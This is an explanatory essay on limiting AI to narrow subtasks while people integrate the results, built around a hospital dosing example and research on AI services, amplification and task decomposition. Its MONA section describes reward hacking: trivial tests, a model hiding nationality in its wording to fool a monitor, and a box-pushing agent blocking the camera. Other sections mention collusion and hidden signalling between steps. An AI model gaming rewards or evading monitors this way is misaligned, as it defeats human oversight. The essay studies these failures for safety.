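# Should AI be limited to narrow subtasks while people put the results together?

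## What does it mean to give AI the subtasks and people the integration?

One proposal for using capable AI systems safely is to give them only small, well-defined pieces of work and have people combine the results and decide what to do with them. An AI system would check a calculation or summarise a study, but it would never run the project those tasks belong to. Offices and hospitals have long divided work among human staff in this way. Specialists are each responsible for a part, and someone who oversees the whole gives final approval. With AI, the main aim is safety, since a system that never handles the whole task should have less opportunity to do harm with it.

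For example, a hospital is deciding whether to change its dosing guideline for a blood thinner. New trials suggest that a lower dose prevents clots in older patients about as well as the current one and causes fewer bleeds. The hospital gives AI four jobs: extract the trial results, calculate doses for patients of different weights and kidney function, check for interactions with other drugs, and draft the new text. A doctor reads the four outputs, combines them and decides whether to change the guideline.

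The hospital is invented, but guideline writers already work in roughly this way. *Methodology for the Development of the Allergic Rhinitis and Its Impact on Asthma (ARIA)-EAACI 2024–2025 Guidelines* describes how a chatbot sorted online search queries and suggested questions and outcomes for the international guidelines on allergic rhinitis, while a panel of 30 experts made the judgements and drafted the recommendations. Marques-Cruz, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026) offer a checklist for such work in *GIN-McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence*. It covers AI that extracts data, summarises evidence and drafts wording. They also ask guideline groups to document what AI and people each did in forming the recommendations.

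### Subtasks, and when they stand alone

Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks, whether a person or an AI does it. A subtask is a piece of a larger task with its own stated input, output and test of success. For example, "Put the bleeding rates from these six trials into this table" is a subtask because anyone can compare the table with the trial reports, whereas "Help with the evidence" is too vague to be one.

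A subtask is self-contained if a worker can do it well without knowing the larger task it serves. Calculating a dose from a weight and a kidney-function score comes close. Checking drug interactions is less self-contained, because a blood thinner interacts with many drugs, and which interactions deserve a warning depends on who the guideline is for. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat this as a matter of degree. They define a task's contextuality as how much outside history and surrounding information it needs, and they note that people can more easily isolate context-free tasks and hand them to less trusted workers. They list verifiability, the difficulty and cost of checking the outcome, as a separate property. A task can need little context and still be hard to verify. For example, rating how clear a paragraph is takes almost no context, but there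 is no agreed way to check the rating.

The evaluation group METR tests AI agents on tasks that need no background, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that most real-world work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with a project. Whoever assigns a subtask has to write that context into it, or the AI has to work without it. METR also points out that a self-contained task can still be hard to split further. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a thousand workers could do one each. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a research project on machine reasoning, is nonetheless a bet that many workers can do hard thinking together when each sees only a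 small piece of the problem.

Integration means combining subtask results into one answer, plan or decision, and it includes noticing what is missing or inconsistent. The integrator is whatever does this, whether a person, an AI, or a fixed program such as a spreadsheet that averages the trial results.

### Three jobs, five arrangements

Any divided task involves three jobs: splitting it, solving the pieces and combining the results. Arguments about human control are mostly about who combines the results. Splitting deserves more attention than it gets, because the split determines what the integrator will have to look at.

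*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI split each test item into questions, answered those it was confident about, passed the others to people, and then combined the answers. One item concerned an agent that was secretly moving funds to an unauthorised account. The AI split it into 14 questions about things like spreadsheet columns and payment verification, and answered all of them itself with high confidence. The final answer was wrong, and better answers to the 14 questions would not have helped, because none of them was about whether the agent was behaving suspiciously.

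The table shows who does each job under five common arrangements. The proposal is the second row.

| Arrangement | Who splits the task | Who solves the pieces | Who combines the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | A person | A person, with AI help on some steps | A person |
| AI pieces, human integration | A person, or an AI with a person's approval | AI | A person |
| Human pieces, AI integration | AI | People, often alongside AI | AI |
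| AI team reviewed by a person | AI | AI | AI; a person then accepts or rejects the finished result |
| Fully autonomous agent | AI | AI | AI, which also acts on the result |

The top row shows the familiar arrangement. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), a research review, describes the traditional set-up as an AI assistant in a fixed role that carries out the tasks people assign, while people keep the authority to decide.

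Ride-hailing drivers have worked for years under something like the reverse arrangement, in which people do the subtasks and AI does the integration. Tomašev and colleagues cite the software that assigns drivers' jobs, orders them and sets performance targets. *Human Tool* (2026) proposes a version for office work, in which the AI splits up the task and calls on a person when it lacks an ability or a piece of information, such as a private preference, or when a decision needs a human's authorisation. A doctor in that system might get a message asking for approval of one dose. It would be fair to say that a human was in the loop, even though the doctor had no view of the guideline as a whole.

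The last row of the table describes an agent that is free to pursue any number of subgoals without asking. Tomašev and colleagues observe that, at the extreme, people would have to trust such an agent with moral decisions, which they may never choose to allow.

The second and fourth rows are the easiest to confuse because a doctor signs at the end of both. Under human integration, the doctor starts from separate results and works out what they imply together. Under review, the doctor starts from a finished guideline that already includes a dose and looks for reasons to object. A hospital can slip from integration to review without anybody deciding to, probably at the drafting step. If the drafting model turns the other three outputs into fluent text, that text will contain a recommended dose, and the AI will have done the integration before the doctor starts. To keep integration with the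 doctor, the hospital has to leave the dose blank in the draft or ask for wording only after the doctor has settled the dose. The checklist from Marques-Cruz and colleagues helps because it separates developing a recommendation from wording it.

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish delegation from decomposition because delegating a task also assigns responsibility and authority, and so accountability for the outcome. The proposal splits the work into small tasks but delegates very little in this sense. The doctor uses the results of four AI jobs to produce the guideline and remains accountable for it.

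### What the integrator has to do

Integrating subtasks takes more than joining the finished parts. As Weiss (2026) explains in *Human-AI Collaboration*, isolating a part of one's work and passing it to AI makes that part more efficient but worsens its fit with the whole. Weiss's remedy is to review the part against the goal of the whole task. This requires someone who understands the goal, and Weiss assumes throughout that the user is an expert in the field.

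In the hospital, understanding the goal means knowing why the question came up. If doctors were worried about bleeding in frail patients, finding that a lower dose works well on average does not yet resolve that worry.

The pieces must also fit together. Suppose the extracted results cover patients over 75, the calculated doses cover all adults, and the interaction check used the old dose. Each output could pass its own test, but the doctor still could not combine them.

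The person who puts the results together also has to notice what none of the subtasks asked about. For example, if the trials excluded patients with severe kidney disease but the extraction task asked only for results, the exclusion would be missing and nothing on the page would look wrong. Noticing such gaps may be the hardest part of the job, and the evidence from guideline work is mixed on whether people are better at it than AI. Marques-Cruz and colleagues started their own checklist by asking ChatGPT for entries. They rejected 117 of its 149 suggestions, and discussion among the human experts filled what they call important omissions. People contributed 17 of the 49 entries in the final list. But this was a single model with a single prompt in February 2024, which is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using Artificial Intelligence in Guideline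 Development and Implementation* (2025) reports a case in which a language model found gaps that people had missed. It produced 22 distinct, relevant guideline questions, 11 of which the expert panel had not thought of.

Results can also conflict. A large trial might find fewer bleeds on the lower dose while a small trial in sicker patients finds more clots. Choosing a dose then requires a statistical assessment of how good each trial is and how similar its patients are to the hospital's. It also requires a judgement about how many avoided bleeds would justify one extra stroke, which can't be extracted from the trials.

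Finally, the integrator decides. A doctor who can only approve the package is not doing the integrator's job, so the options must include leaving the guideline unchanged or sending a piece back to be redone.

### A narrow assignment is not a narrow model

"Narrow AI" can mean a limit on what a system can do or on what people ask it to do. An old-fashioned drug interaction checker, which looks up pairs of drugs in a database, has the first kind of limit. It cannot write an email or alter a prescription, whatever anyone types into it. Early expert systems, which encoded a specialist's knowledge for routine decisions, were limited in the same way.

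A large language model that checks the same drug pairs has only the second kind. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, and notes that they are often adapted to particular domains. A general model remains general when a hospital uses it only to check drug pairs, because the assignment doesn't change its abilities.

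The lookup program's limit is built in, while the language model's limit depends on controls over which data it receives, which tools it can use, and who can change its instructions. If the model also has a live connection to the prescribing system, the instruction to "only check interactions" is little more than a request. Even if a subtask can be done without knowledge of the larger task, the model may still be able to infer what that task is. Given a list of doses grouped by age and kidney function, a capable model could probably infer that someone is revising a guideline.

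Generality also has an advantage. A language model might flag two swapped columns in the trial table without being asked, which a lookup program will never do. Confining the model strictly to its assignment means losing some of that advantage.

### What the proposal has to show

Three research terms are relevant to whether this division of work succeeds. Scalable oversight refers to methods intended to help people judge AI work that they couldn't judge unaided. Complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Overreliance, or automation bias, means accepting an AI output when it is wrong.

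There is a lot of research on human-AI teams, but little of it bears directly on the second row of the table. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found only 3 in which people and AI had separate subtasks fixed in advance. In most studies of human-AI teams, both work on the same question. Weiss expects overreliance to be a constant risk of handing over self-contained work, because the person who hands over a task also stops following how the output is produced.

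METR estimates the length of task that an AI agent can finish alone about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, which were mainly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity work that a program can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November the abilities that bear on AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. So for a growing range of jobs, the work can be done without anyone dividing it up. A hospital that limits its AI to four small jobs is choosing to restrict it, and that choice takes up more of the doctor's time.

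Restricting AI to subtasks is worthwhile only if two claims are true. The first is that an AI system confined to extracting, calculating, checking or drafting can do less damage, by error or by design, than the same system in charge of the whole guideline. The second is that the person combining the results will catch problems that the subtasks did not reveal. For example, if the trials left out the kidney patients, the doctor would notice before the new dose reaches the ward.

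## Why might narrow subtasks make AI safer?

The claim that a confined AI system can do less damage rests on four separate arguments. They are easy to confuse because a single arrangement can provide the benefits of all four. But each argument has its own premise and concerns a different failure, and a hospital could get one of the benefits without the others.

Small outputs are easier to check. A doctor can compare a table of bleeding rates with six trial reports in an afternoon, but checking a finished guideline means reconstructing every choice behind it. When the mistakes are within the individual pieces, checking catches both honest and deliberate errors, because the doctor doesn't need to know why a number is wrong to see that it doesn't match the reports. Checking each piece will still miss problems that arise when correct pieces don't fit together.

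An AI system with little context is also less able to plan sabotage. To slant the guideline towards one manufacturer's drug, it would have to know that its table will be used in a guideline, and which numbers will affect the decision. Withholding context therefore protects against sabotage, provided the system really lacks that information. But it probably makes honest mistakes more likely, because a system that doesn't know what the table is for can't notice that it covers the wrong patients.

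Narrow subtasks may also be safer because they are short. Money, access and protection from shutdown help with almost any long-term aim, so a system with plans for next year has a reason to acquire them, but they are of little use to a system that only has to finish a table by noon. Short tasks could therefore reduce the risk that a system pursues goals nobody assigned. This argument assumes that the system's aims are as short-term as its task. Whether they are depends on how the developer trained it, because assigning a short task doesn't shorten the aims a system already has.

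Finally, people still make the consequential choices. If the AI can only produce documents, a harmful plan has no effect until a doctor acts on it. This protects against harmful actions whatever their cause, including when the AI perfectly carries out mistaken instructions. It only works if the doctor can recognise a harmful plan and is free to refuse it.

### Drexler's services

In the 2010s, most writing about the dangers of advanced AI imagined a single superintelligent agent with its own goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people could get the same abilities from a large collection of AI services. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary with the same title, defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources and in bounded time. Translation would count, even at superhuman quality. One service would build new services,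 so the collection could in time cover any task without any single service being able to do everything.

Drexler's most distinctive argument is that making a system better at a bounded task can make it safer. Engineers who tune a race car for speed end up with a vehicle that can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, if developers penalise a system for its side effects and the computing power it uses, training will tend to remove abilities that don't serve the task. Drexler wrote that well-optimised components would have no spare capacity for planning to take over the world.

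This part has become less convincing because developers found it cheaper to train one general model and use it for many jobs than to build a specialized model for each.

The argument about information has held up better. A component can't pass on information it never had, however it encodes its messages. But Drexler requires the information to be absent from training as well as from use, and a large language model has usually been trained on a lot of medical literature. Withholding the hospital's file hides the details of this hospital and this decision, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training about how guidelines are made.

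Drexler also suggested monitoring the boundaries between services. For example, a system that organises food production has good reason to call a delivery service, but a call to a service that synthesises neurotoxins should raise an alarm. He presented the whole approach as a mitigation rather than a solution, partly because the same services could help somebody build a dangerous agent.

Shah agreed that services would come first, since structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected them to lose later to systems trained on the whole job, which had already beaten systems assembled from parts in vision and language. He saw no reason for that pattern to stop. Single agents now finish day-long software tasks, which is some evidence for his view.

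Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe one at a time, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that competes with a unified agent. He doubted that many complex tasks split cleanly. Writing his own post, for example, required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote. He also asked what would combine the services. An AI that allocates other services to new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning and long periods in which to carry out its plans, which would make it close to the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

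Having a person put the results together answers that last objection, though Ngo expected businesses to drop any chief executive who could no longer improve on the AI's advice. He still thought a superintelligence made of services was significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified one.

Wei Dai, a commenter on Shah's summary, raised a problem that applies directly to the hospital. Suppose someone asks a planning service for a plan to cure cancer, and the service finishes on time, within its budget, and stops. The plan could still cause human extinction or include steps to deceive anyone who might object. Shah agreed, but replied that the dangerous subgoals would now be in the plan rather than in the service. That felt easier to deal with, though he could only guess why. One guess was that people can inspect a plan more easily than a system's internal workings.

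If that is right, much depends on whoever reads the plan. Wei Dai's case also shows that a small job can have large consequences. Drafting the new dosing text is a short, bounded task, but the text applies to every older patient on the drug.

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) returns to the idea and gives people a more definite role. Generative models compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to point out problems. Specialised agents then carry it out in increments, within a budget and schedule, while other AI systems monitor the work and report to people. This leaves more to AI than the hospital example does, because AI systems produce whole plans. The doctor would choose from several finished guidelines instead of assembling one, and much of the protection would come from competition between the systems that wrote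 and criticised them.

Rivalry fails if the systems collude. Drexler lists conditions that make collusion hard, including many participants with different histories and opposed objectives, few channels between them, and a set-up in which a single defector ruins the scheme. These conditions are sensible, but a hospital that sends all four of its jobs to the same commercial model meets few of them. The copy that checks the work has the same training as the copy that drafts it, so both will probably miss the same errors, which is a problem even if they don't collude.

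### Leaving the action to people

An older proposal limits what AI may do with its answer rather than how large a question it may be given. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation. In his definitions, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the calculation to a user, along with the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. Karnofsky's example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but leaves him to do the driving.

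A tool AI could take on the whole dosing question, provided that it reported back and stopped, so the case for its safety relies almost entirely on the argument that people still make the choices. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, to kill everybody or to cure all diseases. Any user would reject the first, but a plan with one harmful step among forty reasonable ones would be much harder to reject. Showing the user each plan's likely outcomes helps only as far as the tool's predictions are accurate. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern adds that a tool's answers can manipulate the people who ask the questions, and that there is economic pressure to let tools act for themselves.

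*Cyborgism* (2023) keeps agency with the person in a more hands-on way. It concerns base models, which developers have trained only to predict how a text continues. Such a model has no steady goal, loses the thread of long documents and doesn't know what day it is. *Cyborgism* argues against the usual response of training these weaknesses away, because goal-directedness and long-term coherence are what the model would need to become a dangerous autonomous agent. Even an AI that only answers questions needs them, so a good one would look much like a confined agent.

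The person should supply what the model lacks, such as agency. With a program called Loom, a researcher generates many continuations of a text as a branching tree, prunes the bad branches and continues from the good ones. The researcher exercises judgement at every fork, long before there is a finished result to approve. This takes constant attention and a good sense of how the model behaves. The safety argument also depends on the model lacking agency, and developers have since trained their leading models to work on long tasks alone. A hospital using one of those models could still work this way, but the safety argument would no longer apply.

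Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, turned the same general idea into a policy proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would restrict systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of them. A protein-folding program is highly capable without being general or autonomous, so he would encourage it. The hospital's model is harder to classify, because only the hospital's settings keep it from acting alone. Anyone writing a rule like Aguirre's has to decide whether to classify a system by its current use or by what someone could turn it into in a few hours.

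### Amplification and the supervision of steps

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed amplification as a way to train a system that knows more than its overseer but stays under the overseer's control.

1. The doctor takes a question, such as whether to lower the dose, and splits it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer them separately.
3. The doctor combines the answers. The result should be better than the doctor or the model could manage alone.
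4. Developers train a new model to give that combined answer directly, without the intermediate work.
5. The new model replaces the old one as the doctor's helper, and the process starts again with harder questions.

If $H$ is the human and $M_n$ the model after $n$ rounds, each round sets

$$M_{n+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(H, M_n)\big)$$

where "Amplify" stands for the first three steps and "Distill" for the training. With $k$ subquestions per question, the model after $n$ rounds imitates a tree of people and helpers with $k^n$ questions at the bottom. Five subquestions and four rounds already make 625. As Shah describes it, the tree has to end in questions that the starting model can answer.

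Narrow subtasks might make AI safer because a person working with small answers produces every training target, and nobody rewards the model for results in the world. That person, assisted by many AI helpers, should also stay slightly more capable than the model being trained. This assumes that hard questions can be split into smaller ones and that training teaches the model to reproduce the combined answers faithfully. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a long dispute over whether the system would stay harmless even if both assumptions held.

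Amplification also has the doctor integrate the results during training, but the finished model has learned to do that step and answers the whole question alone. Using the finished model therefore counts as AI integration.

Ought, the group behind the factored cognition research, argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) for building AI systems from steps that people understand and supervising each step directly. It contrasted these process-based systems with outcome-based ones, which developers train end to end on whether the final result scores well. Outcomes are a poor way to judge a dosing guideline, because the strokes and bleeds take years to show up and a system that learns from recorded bleeds could score well by causing staff to record fewer of them. Judging the steps avoids both problems, as long as the visible steps are the ones that produced the answer.

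### Do separate answers give more honest reasoning?

That condition often fails. A language model can write out a tidy chain of reasoning but reach its answer some other way. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting a question makes the reasoning more faithful, meaning that it better reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

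One model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions under three conditions. The questions came from four sets, which ranged from elementary science to common misconceptions. In the first condition, the model used the usual step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought. In the second, it wrote and answered subquestions within a single text. In the third, known as factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context that left out the original question, then used the collected answers to choose a final one.

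To test whether the reasoning mattered, the researchers planted mistakes in it and counted how often the final answer changed. They also added a user remark suggesting a wrong answer and measured how far accuracy fell.

| How the model answered | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a planted mistake | Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, after seeing examples | 79.7% | not applicable | 16.6 points |
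| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Most of the protection against the user's hint seems to have come from answering the subquestions separately. When the model answered them in a single context, the hint swayed it more than it did with ordinary chain of thought. When the model answered them apart, the hint reduced accuracy by less than half as much. This supports the argument about context, since a worker that never sees the hint can't adjust its answer to match it. However, separating the subquestions also lowered accuracy by about four points. Some subquestions made no sense on their own, and the model sometimes asked them again without fixing them. In a second test of bias, where the correct answer to every worked example was "A", there was no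 clear difference between the methods.

The remaining fall of 9.2 points probably comes from the first and last steps, because the model saw the user's suggestion both when it wrote the subquestions and when it combined the answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that it could still ignore subanswers that conflicted with its bias. With human integration, people would write the subquestions and combine the answers instead of the AI. A person who had seen the same suggestion might do no better, though, and the experiment included no people.

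A mistake in one piece is also more likely to spoil the final answer if that answer follows from the pieces. When the model handled each piece in a separate context, a single planted mistake changed a third of the final answers. Checking the pieces therefore matters more when the reasoning is faithful. The exact figures come from a 2023 model answering quiz questions, so they may not hold for other models or tasks. Later research on training shows that a model can learn to pass hidden information from one step to the next, which is a stronger reason for caution.

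### Training for one step at a time

*MONA*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, addresses reward hacking in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Reward hacking occurs when the system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. A multi-step hack requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, so a supervisor who approves each step on its own merits can miss it.

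Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with all the reward that follows. In state $s_i$ the system learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the sum and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

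$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. The system can still take steps whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer can foresee those benefits.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and code that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on proper tests the researchers had held back. The MONA model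 earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

The second setting closely resembles a divided task with a check between the steps. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The model had hidden nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

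So dividing the work and restricting what each step can see isn't enough if training rewards the steps for their joint result. Drexler's rule about boundaries still holds, since the first step had the nationality. But the monitor missed the signal even though it read every word that crossed the boundary, and a doctor reading the summary of a trial would probably miss such a signal too.

The third setting was a simple grid in which a program had to push one box into a hole. With a long enough planning horizon, it learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score twice, but with a horizon of one step it didn't. Even when the overseer's foresight was quite noisy, the program could still do the task without cheating, given a suitable horizon.

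MONA leaves the overseer with a lot to do. It doesn't prevent a hack that fits inside one step, such as code that just lists the expected outputs, or a draft that flatters the doctor's known opinion. The system also still has an incentive to make its current step look good to whoever approves it. The overseer therefore has to choose steps small enough to judge accurately, and then judge them by foresight. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on what a fixed copy of the decision-maker went on to do, the hidden signals came back. The overseer's foresight also limits how good the system can get. The researchers doubt that MONA could have produced move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts at first took for a blunder.

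Because of that drawback, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. MONA is also a training method, so only the developer can apply it. A hospital can decide what its model sees and who approves the dose, but it buys the model after training. If the developer rewarded that model for finishing long projects, giving it four short assignments won't undo what it learned from that training.

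## Can difficult work be divided into self-contained pieces?

The proposal assumes that a hard job can be divided into pieces small enough to give to an AI safely. If nobody can divide the hard part, either the AI does all of it, which the proposal was meant to prevent, or people do it without much help.

The factored cognition hypothesis is that workers can solve complex thinking tasks by repeatedly splitting them until every piece is self-contained and easier than the original. Ought (2018) described the workers as agents "who don't know the big picture". Ordinary division of labour is much less strict, since the engineers who design a car's battery know they're working on a car. For the hypothesis to hold, a hard physics problem would have to break down into questions that someone could answer without knowing the questions were related to physics.

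The claim that difficult work can be divided into self-contained pieces is about ability, and it could be true even if the resulting system were unsafe. But safety methods such as amplification depend on it being true. If the combined answers to small subtasks can't match what an undivided system produces, developers will have a strong incentive to build the undivided system.

One reason to doubt that difficult work can be divided into self-contained pieces is that people working on hard problems draw on what they remember from earlier attempts. When a colleague suggests an idea, someone who has spent weeks on the problem will remember, without being asked, that it already failed. A worker who answers one question and leaves can't do this, and whoever wrote the list of subtasks probably wouldn't have thought to ask.

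### Programming in ten-minute shifts

In late 2018, Ought tested a version of the idea by having people program in relay. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a collection of maths problems that need both an insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both on to someone who hadn't seen the puzzle. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The 103 programmers who took part started 40 puzzles, put in 48 hours of work and solved four.

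The longest chain had 41 people. One line of their code set the entry for a number's first digit to the wrong value, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that.

Players did better when somebody had left them a self-contained job. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. On a puzzle about prime numbers, however, earlier players had worked out that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A programmer can write that test in ten minutes without reading the puzzle, but somebody had to understand the puzzle to know that the test was needed.

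The relay's four solutions out of 40 problems are weak evidence against the hypothesis. The 48 hours of work averaged 72 minutes per problem, about what one competent person would have needed, and most of the problems ran out of volunteers. Ought also cautioned that some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, and that players who didn't know each other couldn't be confident that the earlier code was free of bugs. It took people several turns to learn to make the next player's work easier instead of rushing ahead. The researchers ran no proper comparison with people working alone. A fast reader could take in the whole problem, so the relay mostly tested the effect of short shifts and only partly tested the effect of missing context.

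Ought's other experiments that year tested the hypothesis more closely. Participants used a program called Mosaic to break a question into a tree of subquestions, and each person saw one piece at a time, usually for 90 seconds. The questions came from the reading section of the SAT, the US college admissions test. One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes, but answering it in pieces took at least one to two hours. Ought concluded, with some hesitation, that factored cognition looked "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to answer these questions reliably with more practice and more time.

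Slow progress by people doesn't rule out amplification, which would use far larger trees of subtasks than a few dozen volunteers could complete and would have machines do most of the work. Still, the overhead is striking for a task as ordinary as reading a passage.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Checking an argument may be easier to divide than solving a problem, and it is closer to what a doctor does with results from an AI. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether checking can be divided. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Either way, the expert then argued for the claim using subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step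 and estimated how likely it was to hold.

The researchers combined these estimates with a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if every step in its argument passes. They analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, using 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level argument, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones. This means that 91% of the claims it accepted were true (its precision), and that it accepted 42% of the true claims (its recall).

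These figures look good for a method in which no judge sees the whole argument, but they depend on two settings that the researchers chose after seeing the data. Several judges rated each step, and the first setting was which judge's estimate to use, from the most sceptical to the most trusting. The second was how high that estimate had to be.

| Estimate used for each step | Must exceed | Precision | Recall |
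|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lowest | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| A quarter of the way up | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| The middle one | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Accepting claims at random would give a precision of about 0.49, so the lower two rows show only a modest improvement. The results vary this much because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. The claims were also fairly easy. Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and picked claims that a small argument could support.

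With the settings in the middle row, nine false claims got through, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. None of these shows that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular, although they all sound like support. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and missing evidence can't be quoted.

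The judges had enough information to catch this mistake, because both the claim and the subclaims were on their screens. They missed that the subclaims, though relevant, didn't together establish the conclusion. A doctor who reads several reassuring findings about a lower dose could easily make the same mistake.

In other cases the judges really did lack context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from remarks scattered through the review. If $S$ is the claim, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the full text, Ought describes such cases as

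$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad \text{but} \quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

A judge who sees only the quotation $q$ can reason well and still be wrong. Sometimes a slightly longer quotation would fix this, but when the correction is spread over the whole review, no short excerpt contains it.

### From book summaries to recursive models

AI systems can work through far more pieces than volunteers can. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to whole novels when OpenAI's GPT-3 could read only a few pages at once. A fixed program cut each book into sections. The model summarised the sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. People trained it by writing and comparing summaries of single pieces. Getting the same feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example, because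 somebody would have had to read each book.

The sections were not self-contained. A passage from late in a novel makes little sense to a reader who doesn't know the characters, so the researchers also gave the model its summaries of earlier sections. Even then, only about 5% of the books got a summary as good as those people write. Many summaries left out important details or missed the broader context. One version of the model wrote an eight-sentence summary of Barack Obama's memoir in which two sentences were about a woman named Laura who had breast cancer. She was probably important in her own section, but a worker who sees only that section can't tell how important she is to the book. Wu and colleagues called it an open question how far natural tasks can be broken into parts.

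Later systems let the model decide how to split the text. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) had a model use code to search a long input, cut it up and call copies of itself on the pieces. This handled inputs more than ten times longer than the model could read at once. With GPT-5 on four kinds of long task, the median gain was 26% over the common method of compressing the text as the model goes along. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn to work this way. A copy solving a subproblem sees only its own part of the work and returns only the answer.

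These models still have to choose a good way to divide the work. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) found that recursive models handed large counting jobs to copies of themselves that counted unreliably. A system that split the same jobs into smaller pieces got them right, and it beat every alternative in 11 of 12 comparisons, but it used a lot of computing.

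When a task divides well, a fairly weak model can do the pieces. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) compared nine models, from one small enough for an ordinary computer to one near the frontier. They all scored the same on the divided subtasks, but the stronger models did better on the one task that didn't divide. This is encouraging for the proposal, because a hospital that can use a weak model for a subtask takes on less risk. But it also means that strong models are most useful for the work that is hardest to divide.

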